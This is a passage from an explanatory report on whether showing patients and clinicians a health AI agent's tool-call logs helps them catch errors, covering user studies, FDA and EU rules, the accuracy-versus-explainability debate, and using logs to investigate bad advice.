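Woodcock's participants saw a sentence of explanation, Cox's saw a statement of aims, and Degachi's had links. None of these experiments gave patients a real log of an agent's tool calls alongside both right and wrong advice, so they don't show whether patients who see a log would catch more errors.

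A trial could test the effect of showing tool calls by giving people the same advice without steps, with the model's own account of its steps, or with a log of inputs and results in plain language. Some of the advice would be wrong for reasons such as a missing diagnosis, an outdated lab value or a lookup that never happened. The researchers would record what people intended to do before and after seeing the advice, and how much they trusted it. A fourth group could see the log with persuasive reasoning, because reasoning made people in the hiring experiment use their own knowledge less.

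The main difficulty is giving participants something personal to remember. Woodcock and colleagues used healthy volunteers and a video because giving real patients an unsupervised diagnosis could harm them. An invented medical history avoids that risk, but people may not notice an error in a history they have just learned. Researchers could instead use a harmless fact from each participant's own past, such as an old fracture or a childhood operation, leave it out of the agent's inputs, and correct the advice immediately afterwards.

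The trial would also need to be larger than most of these experiments. Suppose 25% of people catch a particular error without the log and 35% catch it with the log. If each person judged one wrong answer, the trial would need about 330 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference. Cox and colleagues had about 80 per group, and Degachi and colleagues had 57 people in total.

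## What users ask for, what health products show and what regulators require

Until someone runs a trial like that, developers can ask users what they want to see. The answers show which displays users like and find readable, but not which ones help them catch errors.

### What clinicians ask for

In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina, from physicians to social workers. They showed the staff a mock-up of a tool that predicts whether treatment will stop controlling a patient's virus. The screen showed a risk level and the factors behind it.

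Participants consistently called explanations essential but wanted different things from them. One wanted to know how much each factor contributed to the AI's risk level, because a patient at risk through homelessness may need a social worker's help with housing. Another had little interest in this and would open an explanation only if the AI's risk level differed from their own judgement. Wu and colleagues report that participants generally wanted more explanation when the AI disagreed with them.

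Checking only disagreements would save time, but it would miss cases where the clinician and the AI make the same mistake. If both rely on a record that leaves out a mini-stroke, they will agree that the patient's risk is low, and the clinician will have no reason to look further.

Some requests were for more basic information, such as dates. The mock-up numbered patients' visits instead of dating them, and a participant who saw "injection drug use 2022" asked when that information had been collected. Dates would help clinicians notice outdated facts even if they didn't understand the model.

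In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) watched five Danish psychologists use a model that suggests one of four treatments based on patients' questionnaires. It displayed the probability of each treatment, how uncertain it was, and which answers counted for and against the suggestion.

In one invented case, a man feared bridges and heights but had a low total score on every questionnaire. The explanation pointed to a single question on which he had reported a phobia, and several psychologists realised they had overlooked it. Here the explanation helped by directing people to a fact they could check.

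But agreement with the model also raised the psychologists' trust in it. One said, "I think I trust it more because I agree with it", then admitted that they and the model could both be wrong. The psychologists had no accuracy figures for the model during the interviews, and they wanted evidence of its validity before using it at work. They were fairly willing to let it send clear cases on to an interview, but not to let it turn patients away.

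### What the public asks for

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Designing Adaptive Explainable Interfaces for Agentic Health Assistants*, Kaars Sijpesteijn (2026) tested three designs with 11 members of the public. Each design presented the same case of mild fever. The simplest gave only the conclusion and next steps. The middle design added a temperature chart and a few readings, such as heart rate and sleep. The most detailed added a medical timeline, raw data and a diagram linking the user's health information.

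Six of the 11 participants chose the most detailed design as the most trustworthy, but eight preferred the one with a medium level of detail for real use. They rated the most detailed design much less clear than the simplest (2.73 versus 4.27 out of 5), but felt they understood the information about equally well with both. All three designs dealt with the same case, so the votes don't show whether the most detailed design's advice was more accurate.

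Three participants wanted the app to hide medical history that had nothing to do with the fever. That would make the screen easier to read, but the agent would have to decide what was relevant. If it wrongly treated an old mini-stroke as irrelevant, it would hide the fact the user most needed to see.

Kaars Sijpesteijn recommends four layers: the advice, a brief explanation, the data behind it, and detailed evidence for those who ask. This seems sensible for readability, but two thirds of participants in the coffee experiment opened no sources. If an important fact is missing, such as a recent blood pressure reading, a notice saying so should therefore appear beside the advice, not two layers down.

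Many people already trust chatbots on health, even though showing tool calls is not standard. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025, asking each about two of six topics. It found that 66.9% of respondents trusted chatbots' health information at least somewhat, and 18.0% trusted it very much. They trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more.

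These figures may be too high for the UK as a whole. Almost 93% of the sample had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey that Enock and Margetts cite, and regular users had more than three times the odds of trusting one. The survey behind these figures also had no questions about transparency, so it can't show whether people trust chatbots because of anything the chatbots display.

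### Why a wish for transparency isn't evidence that it works

People can report whether they liked an explanation, but usually not the errors it failed to reveal. Someone who reads a convincing explanation and accepts a wrong answer will probably say the explanation helped. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's advice rated three formats about equally helpful, even though they followed far more wrong diagnoses with one of them.

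Interviews are much better at finding misread labels, missing dates and overwhelming screens. They can also reveal reasons for transparency unrelated to accuracy. A patient may want to know which of their records an app has read because the records are private, and that wish deserves respect even if knowing never changes a medical decision.

### What health products display

Several popular health apps show a conclusion first and the supporting data second. Kaars Sijpesteijn describes how the fitness tracker WHOOP shows summary measures such as recovery prominently and puts detailed measurements in supporting sections. Sleep Cycle uses icons for bedtime, waking and snoring. Apple Health adds short comparisons, such as a message that the user has walked less than usual.

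These apps aren't agents, and they mostly display the user's own data. This helps users spot a night when the watch recorded no sleep, but it doesn't show how an agent would combine the data into advice. Google's AI Overviews link to web pages but don't list facts about the user. A health agent needs to show both its sources and the personal facts it used, because a bad source or a wrong personal fact can make its advice wrong.

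Google has also tested a research prototype of a health assistant, described in *Towards better health conversations* (Schaekermann and Sayres, 2025). It asks up to three questions at a time in one column and shows its best answer so far in another. After each reply, it explains how the new information refined the answer.

In a test with 130 US adults who had real health questions, participants preferred the prototype to an ordinary Gemini model for helpfulness, relevance and tailoring. They rated their satisfaction, not the accuracy of the advice. The prototype also differed from the ordinary model in several ways, so the result can't show how much the explanations contributed.

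The idea still seems promising for catching missing facts, because users could see which of their replies changed the answer and correct the agent if it had misunderstood them.

Some people who build agents doubt that users need the full log. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people who had built multi-agent systems at a large technology organisation. Some thought detailed traces were mainly for developers and that summaries would serve users better. One wanted products to state what they can't do, which companies rarely advertise. None of this was specific to health, where users may know facts that no developer could check for them.

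### The US test of independent review

US law gives some developers a reason to explain their software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes certain software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device, which frees it from the rules for devices. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or sensors.
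- It displays or analyses medical information, such as lab results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these conditions. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the version issued on 29 January, includes examples of where the limits lie. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. Software that analyses the stream to guide treatment therefore remains a device, however well it explains its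 recommendations.

The fourth condition, much like the claim by the diabetes agent's developers, assumes that people who can see the basis of advice can judge it for themselves. But the condition concerns what the software is *intended* to make possible. A developer could give clinicians everything they need to review the advice without showing that clinicians do review it or catch more errors.

The FDA asks for more than a list of steps. According to the training organisation CITI Program, the agency recommends that developers disclose the required inputs, the data behind the algorithm, the results of clinical validation and known limitations. It also recommends that the output flag missing or unusual inputs, which is similar to the checklist of requirements and assumptions that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested.

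The FDA is also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains that the agency considers this bias especially dangerous when decisions are urgent. Software for time-critical decisions therefore generally fails the fourth condition, because a clinician without time to review a recommendation will probably rely on it.

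In its 2022 guidance, the FDA considered time pressure under the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has since moved it to the fourth but has not settled which decisions count as time-critical. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is.

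One of the FDA's examples gives some idea of the boundary. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for certain software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk for a clinician to consider, but it will continue to oversee the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

This makes sense, but the dermatology experiment suggests that having time to check doesn't guarantee a useful review.

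Software that gives a specific directive fails the third condition, although the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Offering several options leaves more of the choice to the clinician, but it can also increase over-reliance. The radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses followed wrong first suggestions more often than those who saw one.

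### Software for patients

The exclusion covers only software for health professionals, so a patient's health agent can't qualify by showing its steps, even if the display is complete and easy to understand. If the agent meets the definition of a device, the FDA's other digital health policies apply. Under these, the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk functions. A separate policy covers low-risk wellness products, including some wearables. Covington criticises the 2026 guidance for not addressing software for patients.

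The rules may soon become more specific. In a discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate the devices before release and monitor them afterwards. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a proposed framework based on how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business federation, supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it.

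An agent that explains a lab result would probably rank lower on the first axis than one that can order a drug. Showing the steps wouldn't change that ranking unless someone had a real chance to intervene before the agent acted. The paper creates no new duties, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

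### Explanation in EU law

European lawyers have long disagreed about whether the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) sets out both sides. Supporters of the right cite the regulation's right to information about how a program makes decisions. Critics reply that the clearest wording about explaining an individual decision is in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding.

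The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the question more directly, and its duties take effect in stages. Article 13 requires providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to give the organisations using them enough information to interpret the output. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

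Article 86 concerns decisions that an organisation makes about a person, so it would probably do little for someone who asks an app for advice and then decides for themselves. Article 12 could matter more to them, because a record may help investigators even if the user never sees it.

### Is tested accuracy enough?

Some researchers think explanations are unnecessary if a tool has passed rigorous tests. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus and no trend towards one.

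One argument for relying on tests comes from ordinary medicine, where doctors prescribed lithium because it worked, without fully understanding why. The philosopher Alex John London argues that preferring a less accurate tool because people can understand it puts patients at risk. Suppose one tool is right 95% of the time, and another that explains its answers is right 90% of the time. The second makes 50 more errors per 1,000 answers. To make up the difference, its explanations would have to help doctors catch at least 50 extra errors without leading them to reject correct answers.

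Blackman and Veerapen also offer a mathematical version of this argument. The algorithms that people can understand are a subset of all possible algorithms, so the best of them can't outperform the best algorithm overall. This is true, but it doesn't show that the best understandable algorithm is worse. The argument also has little bearing on execution logs, since an agent can call the same tools and give the same answer whether or not the app displays the calls.

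A tool can pass its tests and still fail in a new setting. One eye-screening model did better than specialists during development, but it couldn't grade many images from a Thai hospital because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen argue that such failures come from the quality of the algorithm and its training data, which openness about development can reveal. They add that an explanation can seem rational even when the answer is wrong.

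One model learned that asthma protected people with pneumonia from severe illness, because asthma patients had done well after hospitals gave them intensive care. This case is harder for defenders of testing, since tests on similar patients could have confirmed the model's predictions. A doctor who saw asthma lowering the risk would have known that something was wrong. London answers that a model with fuller data on treatment would have learned the real danger. That may be right, but someone first has to notice that the data are missing.

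Tests also can't show whether an agent has the right facts about a particular person. The stroke score may be accurate for thousands of patients and still return 0 for a man whose mini-stroke the agent missed. Good test results are probably a better reason to trust the calculator than a list of its inputs, but the list is more useful for checking whether the agent used it correctly for him.

Blackman and Veerapen conclude that explanations aren't necessary when a clinician makes the decision and can draw on other information, but they reject black boxes that decide alone. A patient using an agent at home falls somewhere between these cases, because the patient makes the decision but usually lacks the examination, training and other tests that a clinician could use to question the advice.

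### Logs after something goes wrong

A log can be useful even if no patient reads it. Suppose the man follows the agent's advice, takes no blood thinner and later has a stroke. An investigator would want to know how the agent reached a score of 0, and could use the log to distinguish between several possible causes.

| What the log shows | Where the failure probably happened |
|---|---|
| The agent never searched the older letters | The agent's choice of tool calls |
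| It searched, but the hospital system returned nothing | The records or the connection to them |
| It received the letter but sent "no" to the calculator | The agent's reading of the letter |
| It sent "yes", but the calculator returned 0 | The calculator |
| The calculator returned 2, but the answer said 0 | The model that wrote the answer |

The man would have read the same advice in all five cases. A model's explanation afterwards might also be much the same each time, so it would be a poor substitute for the log.

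Finding the cause would also help other patients. If a faulty calculator had been in use for three days, the company could search its logs for everyone who received a score from it and warn them. Without logs, it might have to contact every user, though it would more likely contact nobody. One builder told Naik and colleagues that people usually don't care about transparency "until it is relevant for them", and wanted an audit log to reconstruct unexpected behaviour.

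Lawyers disagree about how much explanations would matter in court. Some argue that a doctor can't defend following or rejecting an AI's advice without knowing the reasons for it. Others reply that courts ask whether the doctor acted reasonably, and that doctors already rely on machines they don't fully understand. Blackman and Veerapen also cite the view that expert witnesses would need records of how the AI was trained, validated and tested more than an explanation produced by software. Those records describe the AI in general, so a log would still be necessary to show what it did for a particular patient.

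Showing the steps could also shift blame onto users. If the app had shown the man "Earlier stroke or mini-stroke: no", the company might argue that he should have corrected it. That would be unfair if the line was three taps away or used a term he didn't know. To settle such a dispute, the company would need to have recorded what appeared on his screen, as well as the tool calls, inputs, results and software versions.

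Such a record would contain a lot of private medical information, and keeping it for years would increase the harm from a data breach. Deleting it after a few weeks would reduce that risk, but the record would then be gone if bad advice led to a stroke much later.
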